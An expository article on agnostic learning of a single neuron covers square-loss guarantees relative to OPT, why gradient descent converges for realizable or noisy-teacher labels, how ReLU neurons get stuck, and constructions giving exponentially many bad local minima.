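# Agnostic learning of a single neuron: fitting one neuron when nothing is assumed about the labels

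## What does it mean to learn a neuron when nothing is assumed about the labels?

Agnostic learning of a single neuron is a problem in computational learning theory, which studies what algorithms can learn from examples and how much data and computation they need. A neuron, the smallest unit of a neural network, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function of one variable to that sum. A learning algorithm (the "learner") receives examples, each an input paired with a number called its label, and looks for weights that bring the neuron's outputs close to the labels. "Agnostic" means that nothing is assumed about how the labels were produced.

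If another neuron produced the labels, gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, provably finds that neuron under mild conditions. Without that assumption, the proofs fail and matching the best neuron becomes computationally hard, so theorists have settled for weaker guarantees. In *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) studied this small case partly because it already presents two common obstacles in the analysis of deep networks. The loss is nonconvex (its graph need not be a single bowl) and can have kinks.

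Kearns, Schapire and Sellie coined the term "agnostic learning", from a root meaning "not known", in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994). They adapted the model from work that David Haussler published in 1992. Haussler had asked how many examples a learner needs, while Kearns and colleagues asked what a learner can do in reasonable computing time.

### The neuron, its loss and gradient descent

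Write an input as a vector x of d numbers and the weights as a vector w of the same length. The neuron is the function

x ↦ σ(w·x), with w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d,

and σ is its activation. The learner knows σ, unless stated otherwise, and has to find w. The most common activation is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, σ(z) = max(0, z). The leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative z, for instance 0.1z. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. None of these ever decreases, and all are Lipschitz, which means that their slope never exceeds some fixed number. They differ in one respect that matters a great deal later: the ReLU is completely flat for negative z, while the leaky ReLU and the sigmoid rise everywhere.

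Two other activations give older problems. With σ(z) = z, the task is ordinary linear regression. With σ equal to the sign function, the task is learning a halfspace, a classifier that outputs yes on one side of a plane and no on the other.

The square loss measures how badly a weight vector does on the distribution that generates the examples:

L(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − y)²].

The learner cannot compute this average, because it does not know the distribution. It has only n independent examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n), and from them it can compute the loss on the sample,

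L̂(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Frei and colleagues put ½ in front of both expressions, which halves every loss and removes a factor of 2 from the derivative. With that convention, gradient descent with step size η repeats the update

w_(t+1) = w_t − (η/n) Σᵢ (σ(w_t·xᵢ) − yᵢ) · σ′(w_t·xᵢ) · xᵢ.

Each example contributes the product of its current error, the slope of the activation at the current weighted sum, and the input. If the neuron's output is too high on xᵢ, the update subtracts a multiple of xᵢ from the weights, which lowers w·xᵢ. For a ReLU, the slope is zero whenever w·xᵢ is negative, so such an example doesn't affect the step, however wrong the output is. The ReLU has no derivative at z = 0, and Frei and colleagues set σ′(0) = 1. They also start from w = 0, where w·xᵢ = 0 for every example, so the weights would never change if σ′(0) were 0 instead.

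### Where the labels come from

In the realizable setting, the labels are exactly y = σ(v·x) for some unknown v. For example, if σ is the ReLU and v = (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 1) always has label 1.4 and the input (−1, 0) always has label 0. Some neuron has zero loss, and the task is to find it.

The noisy teacher setting allows random error around such a neuron, as long as the error averages to zero at each input. With the same v, the input (1, 1) might carry the label 1.2 half the time and 1.6 the other half. Logistic regression is another instance: σ is the sigmoid, and the label is 1 with probability σ(v·x) and 0 otherwise. Zero-mean noise is fairly harmless, because it drops out of the cross term when one expands the square:

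L(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²] + L(v).

The noise adds a fixed amount L(v) to the loss of every neuron, and v remains the best choice.

The agnostic setting permits any relation between x and y. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian (each coordinate an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1) and the label is y = |v·x| for a vector v of length 1. There is no randomness in these labels, yet no ReLU reproduces them. The ReLU with weights v is exactly right where v·x is positive and outputs 0 on the other half of the inputs, where the squared label averages 1, so its loss is ½. The opposite vector −v does just as well, and no other weight vector beats these two. The errors no longer average to zero at each input, so the identity above breaks down. For v the best neuron, Frei and colleagues use an inequality in its place,

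L(w) ≤ 2·E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²] + 2·L(v),

and factors like this 2 are one way in which constants enter agnostic guarantees.

Agnostic learning makes no assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs. In *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) require the algorithm to succeed for every conditional distribution of y given x. The labels can be unrelated to the inputs or come from a perfect teacher.

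Many papers call this adversarial label noise instead. An opponent starts from clean labels σ(v·x) and alters them at will, and the square loss measures the size of the changes. If the mean squared change is limited to 0.01, the opponent can shift every label by 0.1, or shift one in ten thousand by 10 and leave the rest alone. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression*, stress the contrast with halfspaces, where the loss counts mistakes, so a small best loss means that most labels agree with the best halfspace. The best ReLU can have a small loss even when every label differs from its output.

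Agnostic learning relaxes assumptions about the labels only, and many theorems still bound them. The examples are still independent draws from one distribution, and the weight vectors usually have bounded length. Most importantly, the results restrict the marginal, which is the distribution of x alone. According to the overview in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025), work on this problem, often called "robustly learning a single neuron", typically makes strong assumptions about the marginal and mostly requires it to be continuous, such as a Gaussian.

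### OPT and the ranking of guarantees

No algorithm can promise a small loss in this setting. If a fresh fair coin decides each label, nobody can learn a useful predictor of future labels, as Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, points out. The sensible demand is a relative one. Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, state it for classifiers: the learner should do almost as well as the best member of a chosen class. For neurons that benchmark is

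OPT = the smallest value of L(w) over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ W.

Frei and colleagues take W = 1, while Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, leave W general and let the activation vary too. A larger set of candidate neurons can only lower OPT, so the same formula in two abstracts may refer to different benchmarks. The learner is not given OPT.

The literature has four main targets for how close the learner should come to OPT, listed here from strongest to weakest. Each includes an extra error ε, which the user chooses. A smaller ε requires more examples and time. The figures leave out ε and set δ = 0.1 and C = 2.

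| Target for the loss | If OPT = 0.01 | If OPT = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT + ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| (1 + δ)·OPT + ε | 0.011 | 0.00011 |
| C·OPT + ε | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| C·√OPT + ε | 0.2 | 0.02 |

A √OPT guarantee becomes weaker relative to the best neuron as the data become cleaner and OPT shrinks. Ignoring constants, at OPT = 0.01 it allows a loss of 0.1, ten times the best neuron's, and at OPT = 0.0001 it allows a hundred times. A constant-factor guarantee keeps this ratio fixed. When OPT = 0, all four targets shrink to ε, and the learner is back in the realizable setting.

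Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches OPT + ε under a noisy teacher. In the agnostic setting with Gaussian inputs, as Wang and colleagues note, computational hardness results rule that target out for efficient algorithms. Diakonikolas and colleagues reached (1 + δ)·OPT + ε for the ReLU when the inputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, but their running time raises the dimension d to a power of 1/δ³. That exponent is 8 for δ = ½ and 1,000 for δ = 0.1, so the algorithm is polynomial in d for every fixed δ but impractical when δ is small. They also reached C·OPT + ε, with a much faster algorithm, for log-concave inputs, a family that includes the Gaussian. Frei and colleagues showed that plain gradient descent on the square loss reaches C·OPT + ε for strictly increasing activations but only C·√OPT + ε for the ReLU, and they were unsure whether the square root comes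 from the algorithm or from their analysis. Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans (2019), in *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals*, had earlier obtained an intermediate rate, a multiple of OPT^(2/3), which for OPT = 0.01 is about 0.046 before the constant.

The ranking describes what happens as OPT becomes small, but at any given OPT the constants can reverse it. In the theorem of Frei and colleagues for strictly increasing activations, C is 12r³ + 2, where r is the activation's steepest slope divided by its shallowest slope on the relevant range. Since r is at least 1, C is at least 14. At OPT = 0.01 the bound is then at least 0.14, while the square root of OPT, with no constant in front, is 0.1. Constant-factor guarantees also become uninformative when OPT is large. Pesenti and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers, where a guarantee of this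 kind tolerates only small amounts of noise.

### What the learner may output, and what it costs

A proper learner must output a neuron, in practice a weight vector. An improper learner may output any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, although the benchmark OPT is still defined over neurons only. Work on the realizable setting drew this distinction in the 1980s, and Kearns and colleagues extended it to the agnostic model by separating the "touchstone" class, which sets the benchmark, from the class from which the learner chooses its output.

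The (1 + δ)·OPT algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is improper, meaning that its output is not itself a neuron. It first finds a reasonably good weight vector w, then divides the input space into three regions according to the value of w·x. It outputs 0 where w·x is clearly negative, uses the best-fitting linear function where w·x is clearly positive, and fits a polynomial in the band between them. The result is a good predictor that resembles a ReLU away from the kink, but the algorithm does not give weights for a neuron that predicts equally well.

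A method for learning a neuron can need few examples and still take far too much computing time. Suppose the weight vectors have d = 100 dimensions and length at most 1. A list of candidates that comes within 0.1 of every such vector must have at least 10^100 entries. If the losses are bounded, the number of examples sufficient to compare all the candidates reliably grows only as the logarithm of the list's length divided by the square of the desired accuracy. That logarithm can be as low as a few hundred, so a modest sample contains enough information to identify a nearly best candidate, but trying the candidates one by one is infeasible. Servedio describes the same gap for learning in general, in which brute-force search needs few examples even for very rich classes, but finding a hypothesis that fits those examples is often computationally hard.

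Good algorithms need few examples and little computing time. For the ReLU with log-concave inputs, the constant-factor method of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses about d/ε² examples and d²/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of examples grows with d essentially as slowly as possible. When researchers call the target OPT + ε hard, they mean that reaching it takes a lot of computing time.

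### Labels from a coin

A small calculation shows what OPT looks like when there is nothing to learn. Let the inputs be standard Gaussian, let the neuron be a ReLU, and let a fair coin, tossed independently of x, set each label to 0 or 1. Expanding the square gives

L(w) = E[ReLU(w·x)²] − 2·E[y]·E[ReLU(w·x)] + E[y²],

where the middle term splits into a product because the coin ignores x. Write r = ‖w‖. The weighted sum w·x is then a normal variable with mean 0 and variance r². By symmetry half of that variance comes from positive values, so the first term is r²/2. The mean of ReLU(w·x) is r/√(2π), and E[y] and E[y²] both equal ½. Hence

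L(w) = ½ − r/√(2π) + r²/2.

The loss is smallest at r = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, where it equals ½ − 1/(4π) ≈ 0.420. The formula does not depend on the direction of w, so every vector of that length minimizes the loss. Goel and colleagues use the same formula in their hardness proof, where an algorithm must distinguish labels that are pure noise from labels that contain a faint pattern.

So OPT ≈ 0.420, and a learner can meet the strongest target in the table by outputting any vector of length 0.40. The constant function ½ has loss 0.25, the lowest any predictor can achieve on these labels. A ReLU without a constant term cannot represent this function because it outputs 0 on half of the inputs. An improper learner may output the constant and achieve a loss well below OPT. The zero vector has loss 0.5, which is 1.19 times OPT, so an algorithm that always outputs it, ignoring the data, satisfies a constant-factor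 guarantee with C = 1.2.

If a sigmoid replaces the ReLU, setting w = 0 gives the output ½ everywhere, and OPT drops to 0.25. The average label at every input equals σ(0·x), so the coin tosses, whose average no ReLU could match at every input, fit the ordinary noisy-teacher model with v = 0.

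## Why does gradient descent work when a neuron produced the labels?

Even in the realizable setting, where every label is exactly σ(v·x), the square loss is nonconvex, so the standard argument for gradient descent on convex losses does not apply. Proofs for a single neuron instead show that each step reduces the distance between the current weights w and the weights v of the neuron that produced the labels. Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir worked out in 2020 how weak the assumptions can be for this to work, and Frei and colleagues built their agnostic analysis on the same ideas.

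### Why a step shortens the distance to v

Put ½ in front of the loss, as Frei and colleagues do, and write F(w) = ½·L(w). To leave sampling error aside for now, let the algorithm use the exact gradient ∇F(w), so that one step leads from w to w′ = w − η∇F(w). Expanding the squared distance gives

‖w′ − v‖² = ‖w − v‖² − 2η ∇F(w)·(w − v) + η²‖∇F(w)‖².

The last term carries a factor η², so for small steps the middle term decides the outcome. If the inner product ∇F(w)·(w − v) is positive, a small enough step brings the weights closer to v. With labels y = σ(v·x), the inner product is

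∇F(w)·(w − v) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w·x − v·x)].

Because the activation σ is non-decreasing, the differences w·x − v·x and σ(w·x) − σ(v·x) never have opposite signs for any input x, so their product is at least zero. The slope σ′ is also at least zero, and therefore so is the whole average.

For a ReLU, an input with w·x = 2 and v·x = −1 contributes 2·1·3 = 6. An input with w·x = 1 and v·x = 3 contributes (−2)·1·(−2) = 4. But an input with w·x = −1 and v·x = 3 contributes nothing because the ReLU has zero slope at −1, even though the neuron outputs 0 and the label is 3.

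In *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions*, Lei Wu (2022) concludes from the inequality that the loss never rises along the straight line from any w to v, and that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps never moves away from v. Wu also concludes that the inequality excludes bad local minima for every monotone activation. This is correct if the inner product is strictly positive everywhere except at v. If it can be zero elsewhere, the loss may have plateaus well above its minimum, as it can with a ReLU.

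The argument also depends on the activation not decreasing too much, though small dips are harmless. With a periodic activation such as a sine wave and Gaussian inputs, the gradient at any w is nearly the same for every direction of v. Its variance over random choices of v is exponentially small in the dimension d, so a tiny amount of noise hides the teacher. SiLU and GELU, two activations common in language models, fall slightly below zero for negative z, but Wu shows that for Gaussian inputs their rising part dominates and the inner product stays positive unless w points nearly opposite to v.

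### Activations that rise everywhere

An inner product that is merely non-negative does not guarantee convergence. Yehudai and Shamir's simplest theorem adds enough to obtain both convergence and a rate. Suppose that

- the slope of σ always lies between some γ > 0 and some c₂,
- the mean of ‖x‖² is at most c₁, and
- the inputs span all directions, meaning that E[(u·x)²] ≥ λ > 0 for every vector u of length 1.

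Since σ rises at a rate of at least γ, the product (σ(a) − σ(b))(a − b) is at least γ(a − b)² for any numbers a and b. The factor σ′(w·x) supplies another γ. Hence

∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ γ² E[((w − v)·x)²] ≥ γ²λ‖w − v‖².

The length of the gradient is at most c₁c₂²‖w − v‖. Putting both bounds into the expansion of the squared distance, with a step size η below λγ²/(c₁²c₂⁴), yields

‖w_t − v‖² ≤ (1 − λγ²η)^t · ‖w₀ − v‖²

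from any starting point w₀. The distance to v shrinks exponentially fast in the number of steps t.

A bound that shrinks exponentially can still shrink slowly. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on the negative side and standard Gaussian inputs in 10 dimensions, λ = 1, γ = 0.1, c₁ = 10 and c₂ = 1. The step size must stay below 0.0001, and the bound on the squared distance falls by at most one part in a million per step, so it takes at least about 690,000 steps to halve. This figure is pessimistic because the proof combines the shallowest slope with the largest possible gradient.

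The sigmoid falls outside this theorem because its slope approaches zero far from the origin. Frei and colleagues include it by assuming that no input is longer than B. If the weights stay bounded too, w·x remains in a range where the slope has a positive minimum. For the sigmoid, that minimum can be exponentially small in B, so the guarantee weakens quickly as B grows. They also drop the requirement that the inputs span all directions, because they bound the loss rather than the distance to v. If no input has a component in some direction, the learner cannot find v's component in that direction, but no prediction depends on it. In exchange, their number of steps grows like 1/ε, while the theorem above needs only a multiple of log(1/ε).

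### How a ReLU gets stuck

For the ReLU, γ is 0 and the lower bound vanishes, and gradient descent can fail. For any random initialization that draws the coordinates of w₀ independently, Yehudai and Shamir constructed bounded inputs and a teacher v on which gradient descent almost always fails, even though v has zero loss.

A simple version of the construction uses d inputs, the coordinate vectors e₁, …, e_d, each with probability 1/d. Let every coordinate of v equal 1/√d, so that v has length 1 and every label is 1/√d. Suppose each starting weight is positive or negative with equal probability. If the i-th weight starts negative, then w·e_i is negative, so the neuron is inactive on e_i and e_i contributes nothing to the gradient. No other input has a nonzero i-th coordinate, so the i-th weight never changes and the neuron always outputs 0 on e_i.

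Each stuck weight adds ½·(1/d)·(1/d) to F. About half of the weights get stuck, and if at least a quarter do, F stays at 1/(8d) or above. The theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − exp(−d/4) for this outcome. In the simple version here, a standard tail bound for coin tosses gives at least 1 − exp(−d/8). The labels are small, so even a neuron that always outputs 0 has a loss of only F = 1/(2d), and gradient descent is left with at least a quarter of that.

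More generally, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that once the set of active examples stops changing, gradient descent on a single ReLU is identical to linear regression on those examples alone. In the coordinate-vector example, the inactive inputs lie apart from the active ones, so fitting the active inputs never activates the others. Spreading each input into a small cloud would not help as long as the clouds remain separate. Starting at exactly w = 0 with the convention σ′(0) = 1 would avoid this particular failure, because every input then counts as active at the first step.

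Gradient descent can fail even when the inputs are symmetric. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Learning High-Dimensional Single ReLU Neuron*, Jingfeng Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) studied stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, on inputs that are equally likely to be e_i or −e_i. Suppose that the first coordinate of the teacher's weight vector v is 1 and the current first weight is −0.5. On e₁ the label is 1, but the neuron is inactive, so the gradient is zero and the weight does not change. On −e₁ the neuron outputs 0.5 where the label is 0, and the update moves the weight towards 0. With step sizes smaller than 1, the weight approaches 0 but never becomes positive. If the signs of the teacher's coordinates are random, the expected loss after any number of steps is at least half that of the zero vector.

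The slope factor σ′(w·x) causes the failure. Without it, the update becomes that of GLMtron, an older algorithm that Wu and colleagues prove can reach an arbitrarily small loss on the same data. A short calculation in *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) shows how well the update does without the slope factor. Let v be the weights that produced the labels, let α be the neuron's output minus the label on an input x of length at most 1, and replace w by w − αx. Since a ReLU never rises faster than its input, α(w − v)·x is at least α², so the squared distance from w to v falls by at least 2α² − α² = α². If w starts at 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1, that squared distance is at most 1 at the start, so the squared errors over a sequence of any length add up to at most 1.

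### Inputs that are spread out

To obtain a guarantee for gradient descent itself, Yehudai and Shamir restricted the inputs. Their spread condition applies to the plane containing any two weight vectors that point along different lines. When the inputs are projected onto that plane, their probability density must be at least β at every point within distance α of the origin. A standard Gaussian satisfies this in every dimension with α = 1 and β ≈ 0.097, because its projection onto any plane is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. The coordinate vectors fail the condition because they project to isolated points.

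Now let v have length 1, let w have length at most 2, and let the angle between them be at most π − δ, so that w does not point directly away from v. Suppose that the activation is non-decreasing with slope at least γ between 0 and 2α, which for the ReLU holds with γ = 1. Yehudai and Shamir proved that

∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ (α⁴βγ²/(8√2)) · sin³(δ/4) · ‖w − v‖².

No input contributes a negative amount, so the proof can discard most of the inputs and still have a valid lower bound. It keeps only the inputs near the origin on which both neurons are active. Both ReLUs are linear on these inputs, so the calculation is the same as in linear regression. In the plane of w and v, these inputs fill a wedge with an opening angle of at least δ, and the spread condition ensures that the wedge contains enough of them. As w turns towards −v, the wedge closes and the bound drops to zero.

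A convergence proof must therefore keep w away from the direction of −v and from the origin, where a ReLU's gradient may vanish. Starting at a distance of less than 1 from v is enough. Every such w is nonzero and makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with v, and this stays true because the distance only shrinks. If the inputs and slopes are bounded, gradient descent then converges to v exponentially fast.

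A random start satisfies this requirement only about half the time. The squared distance ‖w₀ − v‖² equals 1 − 2w₀·v + ‖w₀‖², which is below 1 when w₀·v exceeds ½‖w₀‖². If w₀ is very short, ‖w₀‖² is negligible and the condition is roughly that w₀·v is positive. Yehudai and Shamir drew each coordinate of w₀ from a Gaussian with standard deviation τ, where τ is at most 1/(d√2), and showed that w₀ meets the requirement with probability at least ½ − τd/4 − 1.2^(−d).

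The factor of one half came from the method of proof. For rotationally symmetric inputs, Yehudai and Shamir raised the probability to nearly 1 by showing that the angle between w and v never grows. The angle can grow for other inputs. In their experiments with a Gaussian whose mean was not zero, it grew at first, although gradient descent still reached v. In *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) used the loss instead of the angle. They showed that if the loss starts below its value at the origin, it stays below, so the weights never come near the origin and they converge to v. For a short w₀, changing w from 0 to w₀ lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ‖w₀‖ and raises it by an amount proportional to ‖w₀‖², so the loss falls overall unless w₀ points nearly opposite to v. A random direction almost never does in high dimensions,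 so the probability of failure is exponentially small in d for bounded inputs that are spread out and not too concentrated in any thin slab. Frei and colleagues start at w = 0 instead of at a random point.

Even a small change to the neuron can violate the spread condition. Practical networks usually add a constant b, the bias, so that the neuron computes σ(w·x + b). This is equivalent to giving every input an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so the inputs have no spread along that coordinate. Vardi and colleagues give realizable problems on which gradient descent then fails about half the time. If the inputs fill a tiny ball around the origin and the starting bias is negative, the neuron will often be inactive on every input, and the weights never move. Starting with b = 0 does not always help, because a teacher with a large negative bias is active on so few inputs that the learner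 may never be active on any of them. In their example with inputs uniform on a ball, the resulting loss is exponentially small in d, so the learner predicts almost perfectly even though it doesn't recover the teacher. For some other input distributions, the loss is substantial. Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges with probability close to 1 when the teacher's bias is not too negative.

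### What changes when the labels contain errors

Now let the labels be arbitrary and let v be the best neuron. If a teacher originally produced the labels, its weights may no longer be the right target. In an example from Frei and colleagues, an adversary replaces all the teacher's labels with 0. The zero vector then has zero loss, while a learner that recovers the original teacher predicts badly.

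Adding and subtracting σ(v·x) in the gradient splits the inner product into two parts:

∇F(w)·(w − v) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w − v)·x] + E[(σ(v·x) − y) · σ′(w·x) · (w − v)·x].

The first average is the same helpful term as before, and it is still never negative. The second is the label-error term, which is zero in the realizable setting because σ(v·x) = y for every example.

Under a noisy teacher it is also zero. At any given x, the factors σ′(w·x) and (w − v)·x are fixed and σ(v·x) − y averages to zero, so their product averages to zero. This holds even if the noise is larger at some inputs than at others.

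On a finite sample the errors cancel only approximately, and the noisy teacher theorem of Frei and colleagues bounds the effect of what remains. Take an activation with slope at most 1, and let Ĥ(w) be half the sample average of (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²·σ′(w·x). The helpful term is at least 2Ĥ(w). Suppose the label-error term never exceeds K in size. While Ĥ(w) > 4K, each step reduces the squared distance to v by at least ηK. The squared distance is at most 1 at the starting point w = 0, so gradient descent reaches weights with Ĥ(w) ≤ 4K within about 1/(ηK) steps. For n examples, K is of order √(log d / n). The bound on Ĥ then gives a bound on the loss if the activation is strictly increasing or, for the ReLU, if the inputs satisfy the spread condition.

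This method needs roughly 1/ε² examples to reach OPT + ε, and that number grows only logarithmically with d. For strictly increasing activations, the inputs need only be bounded. The proof's estimate of K assumes the slopes σ′(w·xᵢ) are fixed, but after the first step w depends on the same noisy labels. A complete proof must either show that the estimate holds for all relevant w at once or use fresh examples at every step.

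In the agnostic setting, the label errors need not cancel, because σ(v·x) − y may depend on x in any way. The label-error term can have either sign and can outweigh the helpful term. Wu and colleagues have the same problem in their analysis of GLMtron, where terms that average out under a noisy teacher remain for general labels.

The earlier Gaussian example with labels y = |v·x|, where v and −v are the two best weight vectors, shows this. At w = −½v, the helpful term is 0.375 and the label-error term is −0.75, so their sum is −0.375 and a small gradient step increases the distance to v. If the labels are y = v·x instead, the best weight vector is again v, but the label-error term at the same w is +0.75 and pushes the weights towards v.

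The negative sum invalidates the proof, which needed the distance to v to shrink, but gradient descent can still succeed. With the labels |v·x|, gradient descent started at −½v moves directly away from v and converges to −v, which is also a best-fitting neuron, so its loss approaches OPT. Some agnostic proofs repair the argument by bounding the label-error term in terms of OPT. Gradient descent fails only if it stops at weights whose loss is well above OPT. Lei Wu notes that arbitrary labels can create such local minima even when the activation is strictly increasing.

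## How can a single neuron have many bad local minima?

A neuron with a single weight can have a bad local minimum with just two examples, and in d dimensions the number of local minima can grow exponentially with d. *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1995) proved this for the logistic sigmoid with the square loss. The proof covers any activation and loss that together give a continuous and bounded function of the weighted sum.

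A single neuron can have many bad local minima only when no neuron fits all the labels. If the activation never decreases and some weight vector w₀ reproduces every label, the loss never rises along the line from any other vector to w₀, for the same reason that gradient descent works in the realizable setting. Auer and colleagues prove this without derivatives and for any loss that grows with the gap between output and label. If the activation is strictly increasing, the square loss falls along the whole line, so no vector with positive loss is a local minimum.

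The argument holds only if one vector gives the correct output on every example. Otherwise, a step that reduces the error on one example may increase it on another.

### Two examples that disagree

Auer and colleagues plot a case with one weight and a logistic neuron. The input 10 has label 0.55 and the input 0.7 has label 0.25. They add up the errors instead of averaging them, so the loss is

E(w) = (σ(10w) − 0.55)² + (σ(0.7w) − 0.25)².

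The neuron fits the input 10 exactly at w ≈ 0.020 and the input 0.7 exactly at w ≈ −1.57. No weight does both.

| w | Squared error on input 10 | Squared error on input 0.7 | E(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.57 | 0.302 | 0.000 | 0.302 |
| −0.53 | 0.297 | 0.025 | 0.322 |
| 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.175 | 0.377 |

The loss has one minimum at w ≈ 0.013 and another at w ≈ −1.57, with a barrier of about 0.322 between them. Gradient descent with small steps ends at w ≈ −1.57 from every starting point left of the barrier, and the loss at that minimum is 4.7 times the lowest possible loss.

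Both dips remain because the two inputs differ so much in size. The output for the input 10 changes quickly near w = 0 and is almost constant elsewhere. Around w = −1.57, the error on the input 10 stays at about 0.302, which raises the dip from the input 0.7 without changing its shape. Near w = 0, the error on the input 0.7 slopes too gently to remove the narrow dip from the input 10.

### Adding dips and multiplying them

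The general construction repeats this method. Auer and colleagues give every example the same label, y = σ(w*) for some w* > 0, and vary only the inputs. An example with input x then has zero error at w = w*/x, so a larger input moves the dip closer to the origin and makes it narrower.

Suppose some examples have already produced dips in the error at positive weights, and add one more example with a very large input x₀. At the old dips, x₀w is so large that the new example's output has levelled off. Its error is nearly the same constant at and around all of them, so the old dips rise but keep their shape. The new example's own dip is at w*/x₀, so close to zero that the combined error of the old examples hardly varies across it. This dip therefore remains too, and each new example adds a minimum. A parallel proof works with arbitrarily small inputs.

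For instance, if w* = 1, every label is σ(1) ≈ 0.731. With inputs 1, 100 and 10,000, the summed loss has minima near w = 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, where its values are about 0.145, 0.125 and 0.106.

To move to d dimensions, let every input have only one nonzero coordinate and use the same one-dimensional data for each coordinate. The loss splits into a sum,

E(w) = f(w₁) + … + f(w_d),

where f is the one-dimensional loss. If f has k dips, then w is a local minimum whenever each of its coordinates lies at the bottom of a dip. There are k choices for each coordinate and so k^d minima. Sharing n examples among d coordinates gives k = ⌊n/d⌋, the whole-number part of n/d, and the count is

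⌊n/d⌋^d.

Auer and colleagues draw the surface for 10 examples in 2 dimensions. Each coordinate gets 5 examples, which produce 5 dips, so the surface has 5² = 25 minima, 16 of them visible in the drawing. With 100 examples in 10 dimensions, the count is 10^10. A neuron with a bias term can have ⌊n/(2d)⌋^d minima if the activation and loss satisfy a symmetry condition, as the logistic sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent do with the square loss.

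The theorem gives the number of minima but not how much worse they are than the best one. In the example with inputs 1, 100 and 10,000, the loss at the worst minimum is only 37% higher than at the best, and repeating the data in every coordinate does not change this ratio. The pair (10, 0.55) and (0.7, 0.25) produces worse minima. Repeated in d coordinates, it gives 2^d minima. Those with half their coordinates in the worse of the two dips have 2.9 times the best loss, and the worst minimum has 4.7 times the best loss.

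### The same problem without a bounded activation

The 1995 construction relies on outputs that level off, which might suggest that an activation with a slope everywhere would be safe. A short calculation with a leaky ReLU shows otherwise. Let its slope be 0.1 below zero, let the input be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be 1 for the input +1 and 0.5 for the input −1. The loss is

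L(w) = ½(w − 1)² + ½(0.1w + 0.5)² for w ≥ 0,

L(w) = ½(0.1w − 1)² + ½(w + 0.5)² for w < 0.

Each piece is a parabola. The right-hand one has its minimum at w = 0.95/1.01 ≈ 0.94, where the loss is 0.178, and the left-hand one at w = −0.4/1.01 ≈ −0.40, where the loss is 0.546. At w = 0, between the two minima, the loss is 0.625.

This problem meets every condition except realizability in the Yehudai and Shamir theorem that guarantees convergence from any starting point. The slope stays between 0.1 and 1, the mean of x² is 1, and the inputs span the one-dimensional input space. Changing the label 0.5 to −0.1 would make the data realizable with v = 1, and the bad minimum would disappear.

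The calculation also shows how the damage depends on the activation. Write γ for the slope below zero and b for the label of the input −1, with γ < b < 1. The two minima then have losses

(b + γ)² / (2(1 + γ²)) and (1 + γb)² / (2(1 + γ²)).

The ratio of the larger loss to the smaller is ((1 + γb)/(b + γ))². For γ = 0.1 and b = 0.5 this is 3.06, and it stays below 25.5 however b is chosen. For an ordinary ReLU, γ is 0, the losses are b²/2 and ½, and the ratio 1/b² is unbounded. So a constant-factor guarantee might still hold at every local minimum of problems like this one for a leaky ReLU, but it fails for a ReLU. Even a bound of a constant times √OPT fails for a ReLU, because the loss at the bad minimum stays at ½ while OPT goes to 0.

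Gradient descent can still avoid the worse minimum if it starts at a good point. If it starts at w = 0 with the convention σ′(0) = 1, as in the work of Frei and colleagues, the larger label determines the direction of the first step, and the weight moves towards the better minimum.

### How often a random start goes wrong

Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, built data for a single ReLU neuron such that almost no starting points lead to good minima. This matters because exponentially many minima would do little harm if most starting points led to good ones. The 1995 theorem does not apply to this neuron because its square loss is unbounded.

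They divide the space of weights into regions according to which examples activate the neuron. Within one region, the ReLU is linear on every active example and zero on the rest, so the loss is convex and has no bad local minima there. They call such a region a basin and ask how low the loss can go in the basin that contains the random starting point.

Their data repeat two examples in every coordinate: the input ½ with label √(2ε) and the input −1 with label 1. For one coordinate, the average loss has a minimum of ε at w = −1 and another of ½ at w = 2√(2ε). This is nearly the same as the ReLU case in the calculation above. In d dimensions there are again 2^d minima, and the loss at each is the average of its one-dimensional values.

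A symmetric random start makes each weight positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others, so about half of the weights start with the wrong sign. If at least a quarter do, the basin containing the starting point has no point with loss below 1/8, although the best neuron has loss ε. Safran and Shamir show that the probability of starting in a basin with a minimum of 1/8 or lower is at most e^(−d/16), which is about 0.2% for d = 100.

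Safran and Shamir stress that their results describe the shape of the loss, not the behaviour of any algorithm, since gradient descent can leave the basin where it starts. On these data, however, gradient descent with small steps stays in its basin, because each weight moves independently of the others and a positive weight moves towards the minimum at 2√(2ε) without crossing zero.

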